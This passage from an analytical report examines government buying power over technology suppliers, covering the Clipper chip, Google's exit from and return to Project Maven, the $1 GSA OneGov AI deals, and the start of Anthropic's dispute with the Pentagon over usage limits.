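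AT&T agreed to use the chip. Blaze (2011), a cryptographer who worked at AT&T during the dispute, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government promised in return to buy a significant quantity of the devices. *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), a declassified FBI briefing, describes a plan to buy 9,000 of them for about $9 million, probably with money from the Justice Department's asset forfeiture fund. That would have been nearly as many as the 10,000 AT&T expected to have made by April 1993. The briefing was written before any purchase, so the final number may have been different.

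The government applied pressure through export controls as well as purchasing. US law treated encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a State Department license to export them. The government made clear that it would not license encryption it could not break, but companies could export Clipper products freely. A private customer could have matched the $9 million order, but it could not have controlled which products companies could export. AT&T also had a wider relationship to protect, because the same business unit made secure telephones for the government.

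AT&T gave in to the pressure and recalled its original device. The White House announced Clipper in April 1993 and its adoption as a federal standard in February 1994, according to a timeline by EPIC, a privacy group, but no other company ever produced a full product based on the system. Blaze recalls objections that criminals would presumably avoid a system the police could decrypt, that outsiders could not check the secret cipher, and that Clipper required expensive hardware just as encryption software was becoming practical. Strong public encryption programs such as Nautilus and PGPfone appeared in response to the plan, according to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cryptography.

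In 1994 Blaze also found a flaw in the chip. Before decrypting anything, the receiving device checked the data intended for the police, but the check relied on a 16-bit code with only 65,536 possible values. A user could try about that many versions of the data to find one that passed the check but was useless to the police, and so use the chip's strong encryption without giving them a way to decrypt the messages.

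The flaw damaged the program's credibility, but it was probably not the main reason the program failed, since the commercial objections came first. Through its order, the government could pay AT&T to change its device, but the order offered nothing to other manufacturers or to customers, who were being asked to buy a telephone that the police could tap. The government had abandoned Clipper by 1998, when the NSA published the cipher. An AI developer faces a similar choice, since selling a government a special version usually puts less revenue at risk than changing the model everyone else uses.

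### When defense is still decisive

Government demand can still determine whether a company succeeds or fails if its products mainly suit governments. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* reports that Palantir had revenue of $4.48 billion in its 2025 financial year, 53.7% of it from governments. That share has fallen by only 4.5 percentage points since its peak in 2021, whereas the government's share of chip purchases fell by 63 points in six years. Palantir's sales to both commercial customers and governments are growing quickly. Its contract for the Maven Smart System started at $480 million and later grew to nearly $1.3 billion.

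Dubach expects AI developers to follow Palantir's path. Defense contracts offer steady revenue over several years. Classified work requires cleared staff, and a security clearance takes an average of 243 days to process, so the first developer to build a cleared workforce gains an advantage that rivals can't quickly copy. Once a model is part of a classified system, replacing it is very expensive.

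These are good reasons for a developer to stay in defense after entering it, but weaker reasons to expect it to depend on the Pentagon, because high replacement costs also strengthen the supplier's position. Even Dubach estimates that governments account for only 5% of OpenAI's revenue and 2% of Anthropic's. Those estimates date from early 2026, and Anthropic's revenue has since grown almost fivefold. For the argument to hold, defense sales would have to grow faster than a commercial business expanding at that rate, or that business would have to stall.

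### How frontier AI differs from chips

Private money funded the invention of both the microchip and frontier AI, but the first customers were different. Texas Instruments and Fairchild had working chips but almost no private customers, so NASA and the Air Force could largely decide how soon a market would develop. OpenAI already had $10 billion in annualized revenue when it won its Pentagon agreement.

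Private investors and paying users supported OpenAI through its expensive early stage, as government orders had done for chipmakers. The Pentagon was therefore never the AI industry's main customer and had no chance to make its own requirements the norm. Its position with AI developers is closer to the one it had with Intel in 1979, when it wanted special terms from a company with a much larger market elsewhere.

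The Pentagon's position is weaker now in one respect, because its contractors would find it harder to build their own alternative to the commercial product. When commercial chipmakers lost interest in military work, large defense contractors built their own facilities for designing and making chips. Even in the late 1980s, a first-rate memory chip factory cost about $200 million. Anthropic's computing commitments are roughly $800 billion, more than 11 times Lockheed Martin's annual sales. A contractor could adapt an openly available model instead, but the military would probably have to accept a less capable product, as it did when its weapons ran on older chips.

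## Google's 2018 withdrawal from Project Maven and earlier exits

In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew a Pentagon contract for software that labels objects in drone video. Nearly 4,000 employees had asked it to cancel the work. The Pentagon continued the program with other suppliers, and it grew into the US military's flagship AI software for intelligence and targeting. Google took a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022 and dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

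### What Google sold

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because it was collecting far more video than its analysts could watch. Some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven's software learned from labelled images to recognize things such as vehicles and people, then marked them in new footage for an analyst to check.

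Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted Google above any other supplier. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviews the journalist Katrina Manson, who spoke to Cukor weekly for a year while researching a book about the program. Manson says Cukor made no progress with Google's research labs, DeepMind and Google Brain, and then tried Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. Google Cloud began work on the recognition algorithms and on a map display for the results, which Manson describes as a kind of "Google Earth for war".

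Google won the work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, which helped keep Google's role secret. Managers later told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes an email in which a Google sales executive put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. The executive also expected spending of $250 million a year as the program grew. The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, but the wording fits the Pentagon's total budget for Maven at least as well, and Google would have had to share that budget with other suppliers.

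Google's $15 million from Maven came to $10 million a year, about 0.01% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue of $111 billion. A contract worth $250 million would have been 0.2%. That sum would have mattered more to Google Cloud, whose revenue was about $1 billion a quarter. The sales team also valued what Maven might lead to. In emails, it described Maven as "directly related" to a cloud contract worth billions and called the Pentagon's help in speeding up Google's security certification "priceless".

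### The staff protest

Word of the contract spread inside Google in late February 2018, and the press reported it in March. Employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology". The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it. By May it had nearly 4,000, and about a dozen employees were resigning, according to Gizmodo (2018). Alphabet had more than 70,000 employees, so fewer than 6% signed, but the signers included dozens of senior engineers, according to an earlier Gizmodo report. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter.

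Google defended the contract for about three months. It said that the software only flagged images for people to review and was open source, so the Pentagon could use it without Google's help. On June 1, a day after The Intercept published the emails, the head of Google Cloud, Diane Greene, told staff that there would be no follow-up contract. Employees had asked Google to cancel the existing contract, but The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would keep working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019.

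A week later Google published its AI principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". It also said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

In October Google decided not to bid for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, which its sales team had hoped Maven would help it win. JEDI would pay a single company up to $10 billion over up to ten years to provide the Pentagon's cloud computing.

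### The reasons Google gave

In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) publicly tied the end of the Maven work to the new principles and said that Google "honors its contracts" and would help its customer through the change. Greene was blunter with staff. According to Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), three people at the June 1 meeting told reporters that Greene had called the backlash terrible for the company and said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now.

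The two accounts are compatible, since the protest also hastened the principles, but the internal one fits the order of events better. Google had no published rule against weapons work when it took the contract, and its managers kept defending Maven until the drawbacks of doing so became obvious. The emails from September 2017 also support the internal account. Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's head scientist, warned colleagues that the press would treat the project as "red meat", a worry more about publicity than about the work itself.

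Even a small number of departures could have made the contract unprofitable. If Google kept a quarter of its $10 million a year as profit, it earned $2.5 million. If replacing an experienced engineer cost $200,000, the dozen resignations alone would have cost $2.4 million. Both assumptions are invented, but they suggest why a small share of the staff could matter more to Google than the Pentagon's money. A real prospect of $250 million a year would have been much harder to give up. The chipmakers that avoided military work in the 1970s did so because it interfered with their commercial products, whereas Google's main problem was opposition from its own employees.

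Google said it stayed out of the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles and because it lacked some of the required government certifications (quoted in Fox Business, *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*). A spokesman added that Google would have bid for parts of JEDI if the Pentagon had opened it to several companies (Bloomberg, quoted in pbokelly's 2018 blog post, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition*).

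Practical obstacles probably mattered more than principles in Google's decision not to bid for JEDI. In the same week, a Google executive said the company was "heavily pursuing" contracts that let agencies use several clouds (Edwards, 2018). The Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft in 2019 and scrapped it in July 2021 after years of disputes involving Amazon (Nix and Capaccio, 2021). Its replacement, worth up to $9 billion, went to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022 (Copp and O'Brien, 2022). Google accepted its share while its weapons pledge was still in force, so it evidently thought by then that its principles allowed general cloud services for the military. It may have been less sure of this in 2018. But without the right certifications, Google had little chance of winning a contract meant for one supplier, so it gave up very little by declining to bid.

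### Schaft, Dow and the companies that stayed

Google had turned down Pentagon money before. In 2013 it bought Schaft, a Japanese company whose robot came first that December in the trials of a contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That entitled Schaft to about $1 million of DARPA funding to prepare for the final. In March 2014 Schaft moved to the group of self-funded teams, and a few months later it left the contest to work on a commercial product. Google could easily replace the $1 million, and no staff revolt preceded the exit. DARPA lost its strongest entrant but still held the final in 2015, which a South Korean team won.

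Dow Chemical made the opposite choice over a similarly small contract. In 1965 it began making napalm, a jellied fuel for firebombs, for the Vietnam War. Napalm brought in less than 0.5% of Dow's sales, but it made Dow one of the best-known targets of antiwar protest. Demonstrators called for boycotts of its household products and blocked its recruiters on university campuses. Dow's managers answered that the government made policy and a supplier's job was to fill the government's orders. Dow supplied napalm until 1969, when another company underbid it.

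Most of Dow's critics were outside the company, so they could embarrass it and put off some recruits but couldn't stop work on its other products. At Google the critics included engineers who built the products that brought in the other 99.99% of revenue. This may explain the different outcomes better than contract size does, although Dow's managers also seem to have believed that refusing would be wrong in wartime.

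Microsoft faced a protest much more like Google's. In October 2018 some of its employees published an open letter urging it not to bid for JEDI. Its president, Brad Smith, replied that Microsoft would keep selling to the military and that employees who objected could ask to move to other work. In February 2019 another group protested against a contract worth up to $480 million to adapt Microsoft's HoloLens headset for soldiers, but the chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused to withdraw from it. At Amazon, employees objected in 2018 to sales of facial recognition software to police. Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, said that October that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

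Microsoft and Amazon both had more government business to protect than Google. Columbia Journalism Review noted at the time that Microsoft boasted of its work for several branches of the military. Marketplace later reported that Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist who studies procurement records, had counted more than 5,000 subcontracts under federal contractors for Microsoft and several hundred each for Amazon and Google. That count doesn't explain why Amazon behaved differently from Google, but Amazon already ran a cloud for the CIA and was a favorite to win the $10 billion JEDI contract, which Google had no realistic chance of winning. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon suffered any obvious lasting damage from staying in military work, so Google may have overestimated the harm its employees' protest would do, or its employees may have cared more than theirs.

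### Who took over Maven

No single company replaced Google. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after March 2019, with a different company maintaining them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its Maven work, so the Pentagon lost two suppliers in about a year. Google also kept a minor role. In a 2019 email quoted by The Intercept (2019), a senior executive said the firm taking over would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service.

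| Supplier | Role in Maven | When | Known value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Recognition algorithms and early work on a display | September 2017 to March 2019 | $15 million |
| The company Apple bought | Maintained Google's algorithms | 2019 to early 2020 | Not public |
| Anduril | Support, details not public | Contract won in 2018 | Not public |
| Microsoft | Recognizing objects in aerial footage | From 2019 | $30 million |
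| Amazon | Recognizing objects in aerial footage | From 2020 | $20 million |
| Palantir | Display and data platform | Pilot after Google's decision | Ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion |

The entry for Anduril, a defense start-up, comes from Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019), and the Microsoft and Amazon figures come from Data Center Dynamics. Microsoft and Amazon worked under ECS Federal, the contractor that had brought in Google. Their subcontracts did not mention Maven, but other subcontracts under the same deals did, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*.

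Palantir gained the most from Google's withdrawal. Cukor asked it to build the display, and it developed a pilot over about six months in competition with other companies. Google had announced its departure nine months before its contract ended, which gave the Pentagon time to arrange a replacement. By December 2019, the press reported that Palantir had taken over the program. Poulson doubts this description in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* because public records don't show what Microsoft and Amazon continued to do.

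Palantir's pilot became the Maven Smart System command platform. An Army corps began testing it for targeting in 2020, and from 2022 the US used it to pass possible targets to Ukraine. In May 2025 it reportedly had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a permanent program with its own place in the budget. The fiscal year 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for the platform and a companion system, about nine times the annual spending Google's sales team had predicted.

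### What leaving cost each side

Google lost almost none of the original $15 million, because it served out the contract, but it gave up a chance at the work that followed. Palantir's contract ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion gives a rough idea of that work's value, though Google might not have won all of it, and the sum is small compared with Alphabet's revenue. Dropping out of JEDI cost Google nothing in the end, because the Pentagon cancelled the contract and Google shared in the replacement. Leaving Maven also ended the employee protest and presumably kept some engineers who would otherwise have quit.

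The Pentagon's losses are harder to measure. It had to find and train new suppliers, and it lost the company that Cukor considered the best in the world. But the basic technology was easy to find. Kraus reports that a start-up gave the demonstration that won approval for Maven, using a model it had trained on drone videos for $120,000. The software also spread while Google was leaving, reaching more than 60 sites during 2018.

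One member of the Maven team wrote that the ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the software. This would be true only if Google's exit held Maven back by years, better software would otherwise have been running on that drone's video, and its output would have changed the decision to fire. There is no public evidence for any of these conditions. Maven played no part in the strike, and its early detections were wrong more than half the time, even with Google's help.

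### Whether the Pentagon changed its conduct

Project Maven changed suppliers after Google left, but its purpose stayed the same. Officials had said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson concludes from her interviews that targeting was the intention. The employees' letter had warned that the military might use Google's technology for this. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the US used the Maven platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

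The protest may have had some effect on policy. Soon after it, in 2018, an advisory board began consulting on ethical principles for the Pentagon's use of AI, which the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. They call for human responsibility and for systems that operators can switch off. The timing suggests a connection, but the Pentagon had other reasons to want such rules, and the principles did not prevent it from using AI for targeting.

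The Pentagon also became more secretive, and soon after the controversy it began to exempt Maven from public records requests. Poulson (2024), in *$142 million AI drone warfare contract from 'Project Maven' was silently erased*, found that the government had deleted a contract with ECS Federal from its public databases. The Pentagon cited rules on national security information. Employees at other suppliers are now less likely to discover what their company's work is for.

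Google never tried to bargain over how the Pentagon used its software. Its employees wanted the company to leave Project Maven, so the Pentagon had no demand to accept or reject. A supplier's departure can also change a buyer's conduct if the buyer can't get the product elsewhere, but object recognition was too widely available in 2018 for that to work.

Google's exit probably gave the Pentagon more leverage at first, because it replaced a supplier that hardly needed the Pentagon's business with Palantir, which depended on it. The lost revenue was negligible for Google. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one person on the project said that Maven "brought Palantir back to life". That leverage has since shrunk because the Pentagon certified Palantir as the only company able to meet its needs, partly on the grounds that a competitor would have to connect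 dozens or even hundreds more data sources.

### How Google came back

Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance on February 4, 2025. Its announcement, *Responsible AI*, cited global competition for AI leadership, argued that democracies should lead, and said that AI had become a general-purpose technology. Google replaced its list of banned uses with a promise to follow international law and human rights principles and to weigh each project's benefits against its risks.

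The general-purpose argument has some merit. A company that builds an object detector for drones knows roughly what the customer will do with it, but the same language model can summarize a business report or an intelligence file, so a ban on AI for weapons is harder to apply to it. Still, Google could have kept the ban and written limits into its contracts, as Anthropic did. Commercial competition may have been the more pressing reason. In November 2024 Palantir and Anthropic had announced plans to bring Claude to classified networks, and a month later OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril on defenses against drones. A company that refused all weapons work could expect to lose defense customers to these rivals.

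Politics fits the timing of Google's decision to drop its pledge better than it fits the company's move toward military work. According to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025), the pledge was still on Google's website on January 30, ten days after Donald Trump's inauguration. It was gone five days later. Google also had a lot to fear from the government's sovereign power, because a judge had ruled in August 2024 that it held an illegal monopoly in online search, and the Justice Department wanted to make it sell its Chrome browser. However, no public evidence links that case to the pledge's removal, and Google had returned to large Pentagon contracts in 2022, under a different president.

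The Pentagon's purchases are a weak explanation on their own. If the $9 billion cloud contract were split equally among four companies and spread over five years, Google's share would be $450 million a year, or about 0.13% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. That is many times what Maven paid, but it is a maximum, and losing it would barely have affected the company.

The expected damage from upsetting staff fell much further. An engineer who had resigned over Maven said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' bargaining power. Google had cut 12,000 jobs in early 2023. The engineer also said that Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the protest, which made organizing harder. Manson adds that many technology companies now let objectors work in other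 parts of the business, as Microsoft offered to do in 2018.

Google's sales team had wanted defense work since 2017, so staff's reduced influence can't explain the company's interest in it. Google had held back because it might lose engineers and damage its reputation, but by 2025 its managers had much less reason to worry about either. In 2026 they went ahead with a classified agreement covering "any lawful purpose", despite another staff letter.

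## The $1 deals for US civilian agencies

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic began offering their chat assistants to US federal agencies for $1 per agency, and Google charged 47 cents. Sellers would have saved money if an agency cancelled at those prices, so the government's leverage came from their hopes of future business. That leverage was strongest before federal employees got used to the tools. When the introductory offers ended in autumn 2026, OpenAI started charging for use at a 50% discount and Anthropic at a 40% discount.

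### What the agencies got

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates one set of software prices and terms for all federal agencies through a programme called OneGov. GSA's guide for buyers and sellers, *OneGov IT*, describes the government as "acting as one buyer" with more than $100 billion a year to spend on information technology.

GSA could introduce developers to federal customers through OneGov, but it could not promise the developers any of that money. Agencies choose their own products and don't have to buy from the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated products. They also still have to follow the usual ordering rules, such as getting quotes. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2024), an industry group, argued that collective buying lowers prices only if the buyer can offer something in return, such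 as a guaranteed volume or mandatory use.

OpenAI made the first offer on August 6. GSA (2025) announced that each agency would get a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, along with training and 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models. Anthropic's offer, made on August 12, also covered Congress and the courts. It included technical support and a version of Claude approved for sensitive but unclassified work. On August 21, Google offered Gemini with research tools, image and video generation, and software for building AI agents.

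The sellers limited what agencies got for $1. GSA advertised access to Anthropic's "frontier models", but *GSA OneGov Initiative*, a guide from Carahsoft, the reseller that handled the orders, restricted agencies to Haiku and Sonnet, which rank below Anthropic's Opus models.

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov. If each had cost a dollar, the sellers would have collected about $120. GSA's portal later listed ChatGPT at $1 per user, which conflicts with GSA's original announcement. Even at that price, the sellers would have collected only $3.4 million for the 3.4 million employees GSA counted as having access.

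GSA said it wanted agencies to adopt AI faster and become more productive. A GSA official later said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of giving public servants access to AI, and Anthropic said it was removing cost as a barrier. The announcements did not set a price for the second year.

### Why sell at a loss

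The developer pays for the computing power used to answer each employee's questions, so a $1 contract loses money almost at once. A developer might accept this because people tend to keep using the assistant they know. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls this tendency behavioral lock-in. An agency could copy its files to a rival product fairly easily, but its staff would have to rebuild their projects and habits.

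Early sales also help with security approvals. Cloud products generally need authorization under a federal programme called FedRAMP, and GSA advises agencies to reuse approvals that other agencies have given. A developer that wins approval with its first few customers can therefore sell to the rest more easily. Google's sales team had valued Project Maven partly for this reason.

Federal agencies can also showcase AI products to a much larger market. OpenAI said its 2026 renewal, which also covers state, local and tribal governments, would extend access to about 23 million people. That is nearly seven times the number of federal employees who have AI tools, by GSA's count. Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* compares the strategy to a free trial and suggests that a foothold in government mattered more to the companies than immediate revenue.

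The offers may also have earned the companies some political goodwill. GSA presented each one as support for President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Altman described OpenAI's offer as delivering on the plan. Any goodwill Anthropic gained did not protect it for long, since GSA removed Claude from its catalogue six months later.

### What a buyer can threaten when it pays a dollar

A seller that loses money on a contract gains in the short run when the buyer cancels, but OpenAI and Anthropic stood to lose the business they hoped to win later. An agency could threaten to adopt a rival's assistant and let its staff get used to that one instead. This threat was believable in August 2025 because the rival assistants were almost free and few employees depended on any of them.

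Some sellers were eager enough for these deals to charge less than $1. In September 2025 xAI offered its Grok models for 42 cents, which GSA (2025) advertised as the lowest price and longest term so far. Perplexity, an AI search company, later charged 25 cents. The savings were negligible, but the lower prices made each newcomer's announcement more newsworthy.

GSA could have used this competition to fix prices for later years, but the public terms show little sign that it did. FedScoop found that Carahsoft told Gemini customers they would have to renew at a per-user price and ChatGPT customers that the price would depend on their number of users. Carahsoft's Claude page gave no renewal terms. Tillipman warned agencies in a March 2026 paper that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal" and urged them to secure terms while they could still walk away.

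Under federal rules, a contractor is "buying-in" when it bids below cost to win work and plans to recover the loss later. According to SamSearch's *FAR 3.501-2*, a plain-English guide to the rule, officials must stop the contractor from recovering its losses through changes to the contract or through follow-on contracts subject to cost analysis. This probably gives agencies little protection in the $1 deals, because they usually buy commercial software without examining the seller's costs.

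The risk of bad publicity may have protected the agencies more. Constellation Research's *LLMs on sale* predicted headlines accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of gouging the government once the $1 offers expired, and argued that the companies' fear of such stories gave GSA leverage. Fewer newspapers would report a private customer's complaint about a price increase.

### The Ask Sage protests

Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that also sells generative AI tools through Carahsoft, tried to have the offers cancelled. On August 15, 2025, it filed protests against the ChatGPT and Claude deals with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about federal contracts. Within days it filed a third protest, against the Gemini deal, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

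Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, argued in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) that the government must pay prices based on a catalogue or the market, that agencies did not know what they would owe after the first year, and that they would become locked in. He also said the $1 price covered only the chat interface, so agencies would have to pay normal fees to use the secure versions of the models.

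Ask Sage had a commercial interest in objecting, since it is hard to compete with a price of $1. Its complaint that the products lacked security approvals was partly right. In October 2026, Anthropic was still working toward a FedRAMP "Moderate" authorization for Claude Enterprise, one of its two products in the deal. But Google's cloud products and Claude for Government had FedRAMP "High" authorization, and GSA had issued its own approval for ChatGPT Enterprise.

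GAO dismissed the protests over the ChatGPT and Claude deals on December 18, 2025 without considering the claims about price, lock-in or security. *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that GSA had made the ChatGPT offer by modifying an existing contract with Carahsoft, and GAO generally doesn't review modifications. It makes an exception when a change goes beyond the scope of the original contract, but only a company that could have bid for that contract may protest on those grounds. Ask Sage did not qualify because it was one of Carahsoft's suppliers.

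In Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025), Chaillan accused the government of avoiding competition through "exploitative loopholes". The ruling does make such offers hard to challenge, because many software companies sell to the government through resellers, and a rival that does so can't get GAO to decide whether a $1 price is lawful.

### How Claude left the catalogue and came back

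On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The same day, GSA removed Claude from the Multiple Award Schedule and from USAi, its platform for testing AI models. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that a GSA commissioner had also declared the OneGov deal terminated.

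Anthropic lost almost no revenue when the $1 deal ended, but its removal from the Multiple Award Schedule was more serious. Federal, state and local bodies bought $52.5 billion of goods and services through that catalogue in fiscal year 2025, and Anthropic needed it to turn trial users into paying customers. The delisting on its own would count as purchasing leverage, because a large private company could also have told its departments to stop buying a product.

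The agencies also stood to lose access to Claude. It was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had recently used it to help plan a rover's drive on Mars.

The removal lasted about four weeks. After a federal court suspended the president's directive on March 26, GSA (2026) withdrew its announcement and restored Claude to the catalogue and its own chat service. In May, Claude was still missing from the offers listed on GSA's OneGov portal, but Carahsoft continued to sell it for $1.

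Demand recovered quickly. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that weekly users of Claude for Government grew about eightfold between February and October, and use across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. The company chose these figures and did not give the starting numbers, which may have been low. Still, such growth makes lasting damage unlikely. A longer ban would have given staff more time to get used to a rival product.

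### What the claimed savings measure

In August 2026 GSA officials said OneGov had saved the government $1.6 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI offers. GSA later said about 3.5 million federal employees had access to the AI tools, so the claimed AI saving is about $400 per employee with access, whether or not they used the tools.

A saving measured against list prices is accurate only if the buyer would otherwise have paid those prices for the same quantity. For example, an agency with 10,000 staff might get access for everyone for $1 when it would otherwise have bought 1,000 subscriptions at $400 each. Its saving at list prices is $4 million, but it spends only about $400,000 less than it would have. The other 9,000 employees may benefit from the tool, but the agency would not have paid for their access.

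Even the $400,000 figure is weak evidence of bargaining power because it doesn't show what the seller gave up under government pressure. A developer that wants its product widely used may charge almost nothing without being pressed, as many software companies do with free trials. List prices are also a poor baseline because sellers set them and large customers often negotiate discounts.

The offers may have had a benefit that isn't included in the savings figure. In FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026), Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that some agencies had used the offers to negotiate their own contracts elsewhere. She also said that prices would "eventually increase".

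### What happened when the offers ran out

The ChatGPT and Claude offers were due to end in August 2026 but were extended to September 30. OpenAI agreed new terms in early September. Anthropic extended its $1 price for another month (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*) and announced new terms on October 27. Google has extended its 47-cent price twice, most recently to February 28, 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

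GSA's *Buy SI* page, updated on November 25, 2026, lists the current offers. GSA now calls AI "super intelligence" (SI) and advises buyers to consult their agency's "Chief SI Officer".

| Product | Introductory price | Price in late November 2026 | Offer ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off metered use | December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | 40% off metered use | January 2029 |
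| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

Metered pricing charges for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month. Neither company requires a minimum purchase. GSA also began charging for its own platform, USAi. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage, as Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

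The discounts suggest that the government kept some leverage after a year of growing use, contrary to Tillipman's warning. Gemini and Grok were still almost free, so OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to keep their prices down. But a private company buying on the same scale might have received a similar discount. A percentage discount also doesn't stop a seller from raising the list price, although competition may.

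Anthropic estimates that its new discounts will save the government $1 billion. At 40% off, that implies governments would pay $1.5 billion for usage with a list price of $2.5 billion. If the estimate covers the whole agreement, Anthropic expects about $670 million a year from it, including sales to state and local governments, or about 1% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The $1 offer may have been commercially worthwhile, but it has not made civilian agencies a major customer.

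### An agency's bill before and after

Suppose 4,000 of the imaginary agency's 10,000 employees use ChatGPT regularly, and each uses $20 of tokens a month at list price. These usage figures are invented, but the discounts and licence fee are real.

| Arrangement | Yearly bill |
|---|---|
| Introductory ChatGPT offer | $1 |
| Metered ChatGPT at list price, with the licence fee | $1,680,000 |
| Metered ChatGPT under the new agreement | $480,000 |
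| Claude under its new agreement, with the same usage and list prices | $576,000 |
| ChatGPT under the new agreement, with 200 heavy users | $1,656,000 |

At list prices, the agency would pay $960,000 for tokens and $720,000 for licences. Under the new agreement it pays half the token charge and no licence fee, for a total of $480,000. GSA could report a saving of $1.2 million, although the agency's bill has risen from $1 to $480,000.

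In the last row, 200 employees each use $1,000 of tokens a month at list price instead of $20, perhaps because they run coding agents. This 5% of users more than triples the bill. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester have warned about such unpredictable costs. An agency can set usage limits, as GSA recommends, but some staff will then get less out of the tool.

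The agency could also move to Gemini for 47 cents. If each of its 4,000 users needed four hours to adjust, at $60 an hour, the switch would cost $960,000 in staff time. If it switched at the start of December 2026, it would save $120,000 on ChatGPT before Google's current offer ran out. The move would be justified only if the agency expected Google's prices to stay low for at least two years.

Metered pricing gives the agency one advantage it lacked under the $1 deal, because OpenAI would now lose profit if the agency left. That loss would be $240,000 a year if half of the $480,000 is profit, and with no minimum purchase the agency could leave at any time. But switching would cost the agency four times that amount, and OpenAI can probably guess this from how heavily the staff use its product.

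## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. It had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the threat of losing the contract gave the Pentagon little leverage. The government then ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude and military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Those orders put far more revenue at risk than the loss of the contract did, but a court suspended them after 27 days, and Anthropic kept both restrictions.

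### The terms in dispute

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, a repost of an early decision in the company's lawsuit. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose and strike a target by itself. In other ways the policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, according to the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

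The limits were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down.

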